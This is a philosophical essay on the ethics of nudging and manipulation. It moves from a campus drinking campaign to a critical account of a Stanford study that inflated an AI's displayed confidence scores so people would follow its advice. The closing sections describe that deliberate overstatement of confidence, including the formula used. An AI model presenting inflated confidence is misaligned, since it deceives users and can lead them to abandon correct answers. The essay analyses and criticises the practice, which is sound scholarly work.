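Hansen and Jespersen also think it is a mistake to apply one standard of openness to every nudge. Suppose a choice architect knows that some barely visible feature of a room affects people's health. If she may only use features that people will notice, she has to either ignore their health or break the rule. Hansen and Jespersen therefore sort nudges by two questions and set a different standard for each combination of answers.

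The first question is whether the nudge affects behaviour by way of reflective thinking or leaves reflection out. All nudges act on automatic thinking in their account, but some do so in order to influence a conscious decision, while others change a habit or reflex directly. The second question is whether the person can reasonably be expected to work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works. The examples below are theirs:

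| | People can work out its purpose and method | People can't work out its purpose or method |
|---|---|---|
| **Works through reflection** | A driving-licence form that makes applicants answer "yes", "no" or "undecided" about organ donation | A doctor's wording of the risks, chosen to steer a patient toward one treatment |
| **Works automatically** | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | A switch from opt-in to opt-out organ donation |

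They have almost no objection to the driving-licence form. It interrupts people, but anyone can see why, and the applicant makes the decision.

The music starts to relax passengers before they have thought about it, so they can't easily avoid its effect. Hansen and Jespersen hold the architect responsible for that effect and any side effects. A more serious example is a set of illusory speed bumps on a half-mile of road in Philadelphia. Drivers averaged 38 miles per hour before the change, 13 above the limit, and 23 a month after it. Since drivers recognise the trick as soon as they pass over it, Hansen and Jespersen ask only that the planners be ready to defend it publicly and give people an easy way to complain. The planners are to blame if regular users of the road learn to ignore real speed bumps as well.

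They require more for the organ-donation default. Most people never think about the rule, so the government should actively tell them about it, explain its reasons and get democratic approval for the method.

Hansen and Jespersen judge the doctor's wording most harshly, because the patient deliberates, decides and takes responsibility for the decision even though the doctor has engineered the result. They think choice architects should generally avoid such nudges unless each person has agreed to each one, with a possible exception for enforcing important laws that protect others from harm.

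This order of seriousness is surprising if one starts from the toothbrushing message. For Hausman and Welch the trouble is that the message bypasses deliberation, so one might expect the influences that bypass it most completely to be the worst. Hansen and Jespersen are more concerned about corrupted deliberation than about habits that involved none in the first place. They seem to be right in ordinary cases. A person who has never thought about how long she brushes her teeth loses little if somebody changes it, and a patient who weighs up surgery on the basis of slanted wording loses control over a decision that matters to her. (They themselves list subliminal cues with the doctor's wording, but a message that merely triggered a habit would fit better with the organ-donation default.)

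The savings plan Save More Tomorrow is in the same cell of the grid as the driving-licence form, because it openly asks for a decision. Bovens uses the plan as an example of a nudge that might work less well if someone explained it, because it works partly by asking people to give up money they haven't yet received, which they find easier. An employee can see that her employer is asking about next year's pay instead of this year's, but may not realise that the timing makes her more willing to agree. Whether the plan is transparent depends on whether "how it works" means the visible arrangement or the psychology behind it, which Hansen and Jespersen don't settle.

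### Saghai's test of resistibility

In *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013), the bioethicist Yashar Saghai instead says that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it leaves the options in place and the person could effortlessly resist it if she wanted to. If it leaves the options in place but is hard to resist, he calls it a "behavioural prod".

To resist an influence easily, a person must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from going along with it. The influence must not weaken either ability, and neither must the person's circumstances, as time pressure, stress, fatigue and distraction can. For public policy, Saghai applies the test to the average member of the group, so a trick with statistics might be easy for mathematicians to resist and hard for everyone else.

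He counts the cafeteria as a nudge, but not a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist the advertisement with some effort, because all the information is there, but the pictures make the information hard to attend to.

Deception also fails the test. In one of Saghai's cases, an investigator leads people to believe, falsely, that they loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. They then report liking it more and are willing to pay more for it. They are free not to buy it, and it is good for them, but the investigator has misinformed them about their own taste. Saghai argues more generally that people find it harder to reject a false statement when they expect the speaker to be truthful. A few may catch the deception, but a nudge has to be easy for ordinary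 people to resist.

On a strict reading, the toothbrushing message fails Saghai's first condition, which requires awareness of somebody's pressure, but the failure is less obvious than it might seem. Saghai cites psychological evidence that the mind monitors its own responses and can alert a person when she is about to act against a settled aim, even if she doesn't know what is influencing her. A viewer who firmly wants not to brush his teeth might therefore notice the odd urge to brush them and stop. However, noticing a strange urge isn't quite the same as being aware that somebody is pressuring him.

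Saghai says the test doesn't apply to people without a preference. Sunstein's Mary, for example, would be happy with whichever health plan her employer made the default, so she has no wish to resist it, and the default isn't a nudge in her case. Awkwardly, the same default is a nudge for a colleague who wants the other plan and can easily switch. The test is therefore hard to use in practice, since an employer rarely knows who has a preference.

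He does not think his classification settles which influences are permissible. Some choices, such as those about reproduction or the end of life, matter so much for directing one's own life that even an easily resisted nudge may be too much interference. Many everyday choices matter so little that a public authority with a legitimate health goal may use influences stronger than nudges. Toothbrushing seems to be one of these everyday choices, so a defender of the hidden message could grant that it controls people but reply that the choice is unimportant. That reasonably answers the complaint about lost autonomy, but it does not address the danger that the government will use the same technique on more important choices.

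### When a nudge manipulates

So far "manipulation" has loosely meant influence that seems underhand. *Nudging and Manipulation* (Wilkinson, 2013) defines it more exactly, as intentionally influencing someone by methods that pervert the way she chooses. An accidental arrangement of food isn't manipulation, because nobody intends its effect. A deliberate reminder isn't manipulation either if it only helps people do what they had already decided to do. Wilkinson also thinks consent can affect whether manipulation infringes autonomy. For example, a smoker who asks a hypnotist to make cigarettes repulsive to her has chosen to be influenced in that way.

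This explains why some nudges can be manipulative even if others are not, but much depends on what counts as perverting a choice. Sunstein (2025) suggests an answer in *Defining Manipulation*. He says there is no single definition, but proposes to understand manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He thinks this covers many cases of trickery and covert influence, and helps distinguish manipulation from both coercion and deception.

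The definition fits Hausman and Welch's two cases well. Although the seat-belt law is coercive, the driver can still reflect on how to respond to it. The toothbrushing message contains no threat or falsehood, but it does not engage the viewer's capacity to reflect.

It also concedes something to the critics. A decade earlier, *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2015) had responded to the charge that nudges threaten human agency. It argued that people fully retain their agency because nudges don't compromise freedom of choice, and that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. The first part of that reply addresses only the narrow kind of freedom in step 1 of Hausman and Welch's argument. If manipulation is a failure to respect deliberation, an influence can manipulate a person who is still free to choose any option, so the choice architect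 has to show more than that the options are open.

Hausman had complained that Sunstein tended to avoid this question. When critics objected to nudges that exploit people's irrationality, Sunstein answered that many nudges are educative. That is true of warnings and labels, but it does not defend the nudges the critics objected to.

Defaults are the difficult case. A pension default doesn't prevent employees from thinking about their savings, and the employer may give them all the information they need, but it is so effective partly because many of them won't think about it. One test of whether the employer respects their capacity for reflection is whether she would mind if they all used it. If she believes that most of them want to save, and would be content for every one of them to study the figures, she isn't relying on their thoughtlessness in any objectionable way. The default looks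 much more like manipulation if she expects them to leave the plan as soon as they understand it.

### What the public thinks

Surveys can help show whether people resent covert nudges. In *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013) asked people about programmes that an employer might use to improve employees' decisions. Respondents favoured influences that work through conscious thought over those that work unconsciously.

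The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein studied the opposition in more detail in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (2018). They ran three online experiments with students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States. The experiment about saving had 1,117 participants: 345 in Germany, 462 in Israel and 310 in the United States. All the policies were hypothetical.

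Arad and Rubinstein asked people what they thought of two government nudges, a default savings rate and background music in workplace cafeterias to encourage healthy eating. A majority was in favour in almost every case, but between 28% and 53% viewed the nudge negatively, depending on the country and the nudge.

Sunstein's nationally representative American survey found somewhat less opposition. The two results don't conflict much, since both found majority support in most cases, and students at six universities may not hold the same views as the general population. The methods also differed. Arad and Rubinstein point out that someone who says she approves of a nudge may mean only that she likes its goal or expects it to work.

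To separate these things, they gave students a choice between two policies with the same goal, one that informed people and one that nudged them. They kept the informative policy's effectiveness fixed and varied the nudge's, to find out how much effectiveness students would give up for the method they preferred. Between 21% and 37% preferred a phone app with nutritional information to a rule that menus must list the healthiest dishes first, even when the rule would work better. Between 55% and 67% preferred labels on healthy food to background music, even when the music would work better.

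The stronger resistance to the music is what we would expect from Bovens's account, since a diner can see the order of a menu but may not know that the music is meant to affect her lunch. The two cases aren't fully comparable, though, because the informative policy was an app in one and a label in the other.

In the savings experiment, some students imagined an account into which they could pay up to 8% of their salary, and decided whether to join an arrangement that would deduct the full 8% automatically. Others imagined that the government had required their employer to enrol them in the same arrangement, and decided whether to leave. More students chose to join than chose to stay after the government had enrolled them. It seems that some of those who left would have saved the money if the government had not intervened. Arad and Rubinstein note that Loewenstein and colleagues found no such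 effect when they alerted people to a default. The students had no real savings to lose by leaving, so they may have been quicker to protest than real employees would be.

Concerns that nudges are manipulative and could lead to interventions without consent explained much of the opposition. Many students who supported the nudges had the same concerns. In Israel and the United States, students objected less to a healthy-eating nudge when it came from an employer instead of the government, while in Germany the source made no difference. The Israeli and American students may trust employers more, or think it is easier to leave a job than a country.

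## The campus drinking campaign: steering people with a true figure

College students often think that other students drink more than they really do. Universities in Montana ran a campaign to correct this by telling students, truthfully, that 81% of Montana college students have four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Thaler and Sunstein describe the campaign in *Nudge*, and Saghai uses it as one of his test cases. The hope is that students who drink to keep up with their peers will drink less once they learn that most students drink less than they thought.

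Suppose a first-year student believes that half of all students have five or more drinks a week, when only 19% do. The university's poster tells her nothing false, and it changes only her belief about other students. She can still go to the same parties and buy the same drinks at the same prices. A confidence score on an AI's answer also works by changing a belief, so it resembles the campaign more closely than it resembles the cafeteria or the pension default.

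### What such campaigns have achieved

Many colleges have run "social norms" campaigns of this kind. At Michigan State University, the share of students who had eight or more drinks fell from 27.8% in 2000 to 16.5% in 2014, according to the university's news site, MSUToday (2020). Larry Hembroff, the research's lead author, called the results remarkable. But he was director of research at the university's National Social Norms Center, and drinking might have fallen over those 14 years without the campaign. The campaign also encouraged students to use a designated driver or alternate alcohol with water, and Hembroff was surprised by how much those messages reduced harm. Those messages gave practical advice, so their success is little evidence of how students respond to learning what others drink.

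Montana also had a campaign against drink-driving, aimed at young adults in the west of the state. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, reports that the campaign reduced people's overestimates of how often their peers drove after drinking. The share who said they did so themselves fell by 13.7% in relative terms, which would be a drop from 20 in 100 to about 17, for example. These figures are self-reported, and people who have just learned that drink-driving is unusual may be less willing to admit to it.

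Better evidence comes from *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, which compared colleges that ran a campaign with colleges that didn't. Students at the campaign colleges had a lower relative risk of alcohol consumption, and the effect seemed to increase with the intensity of the campaign. Still, this is one trial. In its research summary, *Social norms campaigns on alcohol misuse among college students*, County Health Rankings finds only "some evidence" of a small effect on excessive drinking and on the amount students drink, and calls for more studies. Group feedback is less likely than online or face-to-face feedback to change how often students drink.

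Defenders of the campaign therefore shouldn't assume that it has a large benefit. The figure could even do some harm, because a student who has one drink a week learns that she could have three more and still be in the majority.

### Is it a nudge or just information?

Saghai thinks a student who reads the figure only partly deliberates. The number acts as an anchor, which pulls her later estimates towards it, and the mention of other students invokes a social norm. Together they channel her thinking in one direction. He says the campaign qualifies as a nudge, but later in the article he leaves it off his list of examples that qualify.

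Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, denies that the campaign is a nudge. He defines a nudge as a feature of a situation that enables someone to use a heuristic she is already disposed to use. A heuristic is a rule for deciding on the basis of only a few considerations. A pre-selected option, for example, lets people follow the rule "if you can't make an informed decision, do nothing". Supplying a fact doesn't in itself enable anyone to use a heuristic, so Parmer classes the campaign as persuasion, as Hausman and Welch do.

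Parmer has a point, but the university also chose which fact to supply. It could have said that 19% of students have five or more drinks a week, which is the same information, or explained what alcohol does to their sleep. It presumably chose the majority figure because people tend to do what most others do. That choice makes the campaign a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's broad definition, and Sunstein would call it an educative one. But the label matters less than whether the figure gives students a good reason to drink less.

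### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that even nudges that look much less like information give people reasons. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he rejects a premise that many defenders and critics of nudging share, which is that nudges bypass reasoning. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A reason is a consideration for or against doing or believing something.
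2. A mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their force, even if it is quick and unconscious.
3. People tend to treat a default, or an option that someone has made prominent, as an implicit recommendation.
4. A recommendation from someone competent and well-meaning is evidence that the option is a good one.
5. So a person who follows such a default is usually responding to a reason, whether or not she could state it.

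Levy supports this with a study in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists. When the researchers asked whether to order a scan, 54% said yes. When they said that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, because they thought only the clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs. That seems right, since the other doctor may have noticed something. But the study doesn't show that this evidence justifies a difference of 17 percentage points, and some specialists may have found it easier to leave the order alone.

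He concludes that if a bad default gives people a bad reason, a planner who leaves it in place out of respect for their autonomy is harming that autonomy.

The drinking campaign suits Levy's account better than most defaults do, because the student doesn't have to infer a recommendation from the way someone has arranged her options. The figure bears directly on her decision if she drinks partly to fit in, but if she has six drinks a week because she enjoys them, it gives her little reason to stop and she can reasonably ignore it.

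### Objections to Levy

One objection is that Levy's account counts too many influences as reasons. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, argues that many nudges that act only on automatic processes do bypass reasoning. With anchoring, for example, students might give higher estimates of campus drinking because they had just seen a bus route number, and it would be hard to call that number evidence.

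Levy can answer that a process may have the function of responding to reasons and still misfire. He says this about voters who favour the first name on a ballot, even where officials drew the order by lot and so recommended nobody. Parmer is sympathetic to Levy but thinks this answer is incomplete. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no good reason to buy cigarettes. To say that the process has misfired here, we need to know what it does when it works properly, and Parmer thinks Levy describes only its symptoms, such as speed and lack of effort. This is a serious objection because, without an account of how the process properly works, Levy could count every success as reasoning and dismiss every failure as a misfire.

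Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, argues that Levy's defence proves too much because it also extends to some interventions that act directly on the brain without consent, although intuitively these don't treat people as rational agents. He begins with a similar defence by Andreas Schmidt, who considers a way of deciding rational if it reliably helps a person achieve her ends in her environment. Douglas imagines prison staff who spray a thirst-inducing hormone into a cafeteria because the prisoners drink too little water. The staff tell the prisoners about it, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Thirst normally leads people to drink when they need to, so by Schmidt's standard the spray seems to work through a rational process. The objection has less force against the drinking campaign because, unlike a hormone,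 the campaign makes a claim that students can dispute.

Levy has since accepted some limits to his view. In *Response to Commentators*, he agrees with Catarina Dutilh Novaes that people sometimes draw attention to something to criticise it. A poster about the 19% who drink more would do that, although some readers might take it as a sign that heavy drinking is common. He also thinks it is fairly rational that people more readily believe a claim they have heard repeatedly, because a claim with many sources is more likely to be true and familiarity is a rough sign of this. But fifty posters from one university office are still one source, so a student who grows more confident with each poster is making a mistake.

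Geoff Keeling objected that Levy's earlier work had not shown that nudges intended to make people more receptive to evidence respect their autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replied that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open which uses threaten autonomy.

### Parmer on reasoning well for someone else's ends

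Parmer agrees with Levy that a person can reason well while someone nudges her. He requires that she follow a rule that is good in her situation and be able to drop it when she sees reason to. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every relevant fact, so a rule based on only a few facts can still be good.

Parmer's main example is an office cafeteria designed by a "Wellness Guru" who puts the fruit first. An employee who takes the first thing she likes well enough is following a sensible rule for lunch. She may abandon that rule if she suspects something much better is further along. She may also begin to suspect that the Guru cares more about profits than about her health, and then the position of the fruit no longer gives her a reason to take it. Parmer admits that, as far as he knows, nobody has directly tested whether such thoughts stop people from acting on a nudge.

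He concludes that a responsible nudge should meet three conditions. It should prompt a rule that is good in the situation, the rule should draw on the person's own view of what matters, and her reasons for choosing differently should be able to interrupt it.

A nudge that meets them can still do harm. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers follow a reasonable rule and take the first snack that seems good enough. They could walk on, but they go home with worse snacks because of how the grocer arranged the shop. His plan depends on their reasoning, so he doesn't need to impair it. Parmer calls this manipulation and suggests that it uses one part of their autonomy, the ability to guide themselves, to undermine other parts.

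A true figure can serve the same purpose. Suppose a bar near the campus finds that most students go out on Thursdays and prints this on its posters. A new student who wants company may sensibly conclude that Thursday is the night to go out. The bar sells her more drinks, but she may spend money she needed for rent. The university's campaign is easier to defend because many students probably share its aim of reducing the number who drink too much. Toward those who don't, the university is acting much like the bar, though with a better motive.

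### Noggle's test of intention

The philosopher Robert Noggle judges whether an influence is manipulative by the influencer's intention. On his account, it is manipulative if she means it to make someone believe, feel or attend to something in a way that she herself regards as faulty.

Two university officials could put up the same accurate poster, and on Noggle's account only one of them would be manipulating students. The first believes that students overestimate how much others drink and that the true figure will help them decide. She isn't manipulating anyone, because she is trying to correct a faulty belief. The second is manipulating students, because she thinks it is foolish to care what others drink but knows that students do care, and she expects the figure to influence them more than it should.

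The two posters can differ morally even though a student who reads either one learns the same fact and has the same control over her choice, because the account is about what the influencer does. A separate account can cover what the student loses. A practical difficulty is that students can't see an official's intentions. They would have to judge from other evidence, such as whether the university also publishes figures that don't suit its aims.

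### Can a nudge produce knowledge?

Philosophers have also asked how nudges affect beliefs. Grundmann defines "doxastic nudging" as deliberately making someone more likely to hold a belief by triggering quick, unreflective processes, while leaving her able to revise the belief if she meets new evidence. He reserves "epistemic nudging" for nudges that produce justified belief or knowledge. Kengo Miyazono has defended an epistemic version of libertarian paternalism, on which such nudges are preferable to stronger interference with what people believe.

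In Grundmann's example, Judith has good evidence for a truth but doesn't believe it because of some bias. Arthur knows the truth and sees that more arguments won't help. So he uses another bias to bring her round, perhaps by framing the claim in an especially persuasive way. Judith now believes something true that her evidence supports, but there are two arguments that she still doesn't know it:

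- A justified belief has to rest on the reasons that support it, and hers rests on Arthur's framing.
- Knowledge has to come from a method that could not easily have led to a false belief, and the same bias could easily have led her to one.

Grundmann thinks a nudge can still produce knowledge. As a reliabilist, he holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer has reasons for it. He counts Arthur as part of the process that produces Judith's belief. Her bias is unreliable by itself, but Arthur uses it only to lead her to truths, so her bias and his guidance together may form a reliable process.

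This works only if justification can come this completely from someone else. People rely on others for most of what they know, but they usually have some idea who those others are and can stop relying on them if they prove untrustworthy. Judith may not know that Arthur is doing anything. Grundmann's view explains how her belief could be reliably true, but she would have no way to notice if Arthur became careless.

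The true drinking figure raises this problem to a lesser degree. The student knows the university is making a claim, and if its survey is sound, she can learn the 81% figure the way people learn most statistics. Any further belief she picks up without noticing, such as that heavy drinkers are unpopular, would need separate support.

### The same poster with a false figure

Now suppose the university raises the figure from 81% to 95% because it expects the higher number to reduce drinking further. The student will conclude that only 5 in 100 students have five or more drinks a week, when the true number is still 19.

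Some of the usual defences of nudging still apply. A student can drink as much as before, can easily ignore the poster, and may be healthier for believing it. But the university could hardly satisfy Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, because students who heard its reasons would stop trusting the number. Saghai, who doesn't count deception as nudging, says a version of this campaign with an inflated figure would undermine students' ability to make their own choice.

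Levy's reply to the objection that nudges bypass reasoning still applies here, because the student takes the figure as evidence and reasons from it, but his argument that nudges are good for autonomy doesn't. He accepts that a nudge can subvert autonomy by giving people bad reasons, and he compares such nudges to lies, which don't bypass reasoning either.

The false poster also fails the first of Parmer's specifications, at least if we apply them to information. Trusting official statistics is normally a good rule, but it is a bad one where officials alter the statistics. In one of Parmer's examples, a listener refuses to believe an expert who says on television that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, because she thinks a tobacco company pays his salary. The student could also drop her rule, but she has no such warning that she should.

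On Noggle's account, the university is now manipulating students, whatever its motive, because it is trying to give them a belief it knows is false. Its concern for their health might still excuse the manipulation.

The student also can't know that 95% of students have four or fewer drinks, because it isn't true. But she may also come to believe that most students drink moderately, which is true. If the university exaggerates only when this broader claim is correct, a reliabilist like Grundmann might count her belief in it as knowledge. Someone who thinks knowledge must rest on good reasons would disagree, because the student's reason is a made-up number. Even the reliabilist's verdict depends on the university's restraint, because she would believe the posters just as readily if most students became heavy drinkers next year and the university left the posters up.

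## The Stanford experiment: showing an AI as more confident than it is

In an experiment presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues at Stanford University inflated the confidence score that an AI showed to real people, much as the imaginary university printed a false 95% on its posters. They first measured how people respond to AI advice, then used the measurements to choose a formula for inflating the score. People who saw the inflated scores gave better answers on average, by a few percentage points.

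### Training an AI for the team

The idea of designing an AI around its user is older than this experiment. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that a less accurate AI can sometimes be the better one to work with. In their model, a person sees a recommendation with a confidence score and either accepts it or solves the task herself. A correct decision earns one point, a mistake costs a penalty, and solving the task costs effort. A rational person who believes the score accepts the recommendation if the displayed confidence is at least

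her own accuracy − cost of effort ÷ (1 + penalty for a mistake).

Suppose she is always right when she does the work, but loses half a point for the effort, and loses one point for a mistake. Her threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2, or 75%. She ignores the AI below 75%, so its accuracy on those cases makes no difference to her. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained AIs to maximise the expected score of the person and the AI together, even if the AI became less accurate on cases that the person would handle anyway.

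Bansal and colleagues tried this on hospital records, with an AI that predicts whether a patient will die. The new training lowered the accuracy of the simpler of their two AIs by 0.4 percentage points and raised the expected score of the AI and its user together from 0.694 to 0.760 points per decision. But the expected score depends on the probabilities the AI assigns. When they calculated the score from the actual outcomes instead, the new training lowered it from 0.800 to 0.765, and they found the same kind of mismatch on most of their datasets. The study had no human participants, and they warned that it would be dangerous in real settings to imitate their imagined user, who stops deliberating once the AI is confident.

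There is no need to inflate a confidence score for a user who takes it at face value and acts on it rationally. Vodrahalli and colleagues also aimed to improve the joint results of the person and the AI, but they replaced that rational user with a statistical model of how people had actually behaved. They kept the AI's recommendations the same and changed only the displayed confidence.

### The tasks and the adviser

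Each participant answered 32 questions, each with two possible answers, on one of four tasks. The tasks were to identify the art period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or a person's income level from census details. The researchers had developed these tasks for an earlier study, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021).

A participant answered by moving a pointer along a scale with one answer at each end and "unsure" in the middle. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same scale, and she could move her pointer again. Being more confident increased her pay if she was right and reduced it if she was wrong.

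The "AI" was an average of the answers that an earlier group of people had given without advice. The researchers chose this because such an average is generally less confident on hard questions, as a sensible AI would be. The average was roughly calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.074, which means that its confidence differed from its success rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never told them whether any particular answer was right.

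### A model of how people revise

The researchers first collected almost 8,000 responses from 246 people who saw the advice without inflated confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the people and the advice separately, and how often people changed their response after seeing the advice.

| Task | People alone | Advice | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 55.7% |
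| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 34.7% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 47.5% |

People changed their responses least on sarcasm. This fits the earlier study, in which 80% of participants expected a human to do better than an AI at that task.

Because people left so many responses unchanged, Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled their behaviour in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will revise her answer, and another predicts how much she will change it if she does. Both use 12 facts about the person and the question, including her first answer, the AI's confidence, whether she and the AI agree, and her age and education. Given a changed response and an unchanged one from people who were not in its training data, the first network rated the changed one as likelier to be revised more than 81% of the time. The second explained 73% of the variation in how much people changed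 their answers.

The first network predicts that people are most likely to revise their answers when the advice is confident and wrong. The researchers explain that most people start with the right answer, so confident wrong advice usually contradicts them. This makes inflating confidence scores worrying. The experiment probably understated the danger because its advice was an average of human answers. Such an average tends to be wrong on questions that most people get wrong anyway, so bad advice could turn few right answers into wrong ones. A real AI can fail on questions that people find easy, and a confident display would then mislead more of them.

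### The formula

The researchers changed the displayed confidence with this formula:

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(a|A| + b)))

Here A is the AI's original advice in log-odds. If the AI gives one of the two answers a probability p, then A = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when the AI favours that answer, negative when it favours the other, and zero when it favours neither. The user sees the probability g(A). The term sign(A) keeps the recommended answer the same, and |A| is the strength of the advice.

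The number a multiplies that strength, so raising it has little effect on advice near 50%. The number b adds a fixed amount of strength to every recommendation, which sets a minimum displayed confidence. Neither number can be negative, and setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the score unchanged. For an original confidence of 70%, the strength A is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If a and b are both 1, the strength becomes 1.85 and the user sees 1 / (1 + exp(−1.85)), or 86%.

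| Original confidence | Shown with a = 1, b = 1 | Shown with a = 2, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% | 52% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 86% | 84% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

The values in the table are only illustrations. The researchers' own curve had a large b, which made the displayed confidence jump as soon as the AI favoured either answer. This boosted the weakest advice most, so a recommendation hardly better than a coin toss looked fairly confident. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives the example of a score that rose from 70% to 80%.

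### Choosing a and b

The researchers chose a and b by searching for the values that would lead to the best final answers if people behaved as the two networks predicted. They scored each final answer by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to the correct answer. Log loss is low for confident correct answers and very high for confident wrong ones.

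In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a person gives her own answer a probability of 60%, and the AI recommends the other one. With the original confidence score, she has a 40% chance of revising her estimate to give the AI's answer 70%. With an inflated score, she has a 60% chance of revising it to give the AI's answer 80%. Inflation reduces her expected log loss from 0.69 to 0.50 when the AI is right, but raises it from 0.79 to 1.17 when the AI is wrong. The harm when the AI is wrong is about twice the benefit when it is right, so inflation helps on average only if the AI is right in at least two-thirds of such disagreements.

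The researchers' simulations also showed that the adjusted score helped more when the advice was more accurate. They predicted that it would raise people's final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points if the advice was 75% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and 3.1 points at 85%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also worked out the ideal adjustment for some imaginary users. One of them follows the AI only when its confidence exceeds her own by more than 10 percentage points, so if she is 65% confident, she ignores an AI that displays 70%. The best display for her raises the AI's confidence just enough to get her to follow good advice, except when the AI's original probability for an answer is between 45% and 55%. It should then show the original probability, because the false certainty would harm her more than switching would help. The formula in the experiment cannot make that exception, and with a large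 b it inflates those scores more than any others.

### Results in the United States and Britain

For the main test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly assigned each person to see either the original or the adjusted scores, with the same recommended answers. On nearly all tasks, accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved more with the adjusted scores. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy rose by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. People shown the adjusted scores also revised more often, by 3.3 percentage points on average.

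The researchers then tried the same formula, without refitting it, on new participants in Britain, 50 for art and 50 for cities. The adjusted scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on art and 1.7 on cities. For the American and British results together, the p-value for accuracy was 0.00886, meaning that if the adjustment had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9 times in 1,000. For confidence in the correct answer, the p-value was 4.43 × 10⁻¹¹.

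Fixing a formula in advance and testing it on new people is good practice, and the combined result is decent evidence that the adjustment helped in these tasks. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Only about 25 people saw each version of a task in each country, and the British test used the two tasks on which the advice was most accurate. The effects also varied more than the researchers' phrase "highly consistent" suggests. For example, the adjusted scores made British participants revise 14.3 percentage points more often, over four times the American increase.

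The result for confidence is stronger but harder to interpret. The researchers place confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, count it as negative when the answer is wrong, and take the average. Someone who is usually right can raise her average by becoming more confident in every answer. If 80% of her answers are right and her confidence is always 0.5, her average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. If her confidence rises to 0.7 and her answers stay the same, her average rises to 0.42.

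The gains were larger on art and cities, where the advice was about 90% and 87% accurate, than on sarcasm and census, where it was 78% accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues explain that a more confident display makes people rely more on all the advice, which helps most when the advice is good.

Calibration may also be part of the explanation. The error of 0.074 is for all four tasks together. If wrong advice counts as negative, the advice had a similar average strength in every task, even though it was right more often on art and cities. This suggests that the original scores were too low for those two tasks. The researchers had also told people that the advice was about 80% accurate, which was too low for art. Some of the gain on art may therefore have come from making the adviser look as good as it was. That is a reason to calibrate each task separately, but not to raise a score that is already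 correct.

### Does the adjusted score inform people better?

Vodrahalli and colleagues ran another experiment on the art task to compare the formula with cruder changes. They divided 100 Americans into four groups. The first saw the original scores, the second saw the adjusted scores, the third saw the same moderate confidence beside every recommendation, and the fourth saw the same very high confidence every time. The groups differed in accuracy at the start, so the researchers also calculated the gains after grouping responses by the person's first answer.

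| Displayed confidence | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain, grouped by first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Adjusted by the formula | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always moderate | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always very high | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The researchers prefer the formula because it gave about the same accuracy as the very high constant score and led people to revise more often. But people who saw a constant score, which can't help anyone tell good advice from bad, did about as well as those who saw the optimised scores. The groups were small, with 23 to 28 people each, but the results suggest that people benefited mainly because they followed the advice more, not because they judged it better. Even with the adjusted scores, they answered only 82.7% of the questions correctly, whereas copying the advice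 every time would have given about 90%.

This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation that the adjustment can be a "nudge" that helps people absorb the information. They say a user who sees 0.7 may not fully grasp what it means, because people are not very good at intuitive probability. If that were the main reason for the gain, a score that varies with the AI's reliability should have done clearly better than one that never changes.

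### What the researchers recommend

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the change can mislead users. They say they are not proposing it for practical applications and want only to show why designers should model human behaviour. Later in the paper, they argue that designers could use the method in practice if they had an accurate model of how people respond. The two statements are compatible because the researchers don't claim to have such a model.

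James Zou, the senior author, was more enthusiastic in the Stanford HAI article. He said developers should train AI "to directly optimize for downstream human performance". He accepted that an overconfident AI could persuade someone to change a right answer to a wrong one, but considered such errors inevitable because a fallible human makes the final decision. This reply is weak because, although people will make some mistakes with any display, a designer who inflates the score causes mistakes that those users would not otherwise have made.

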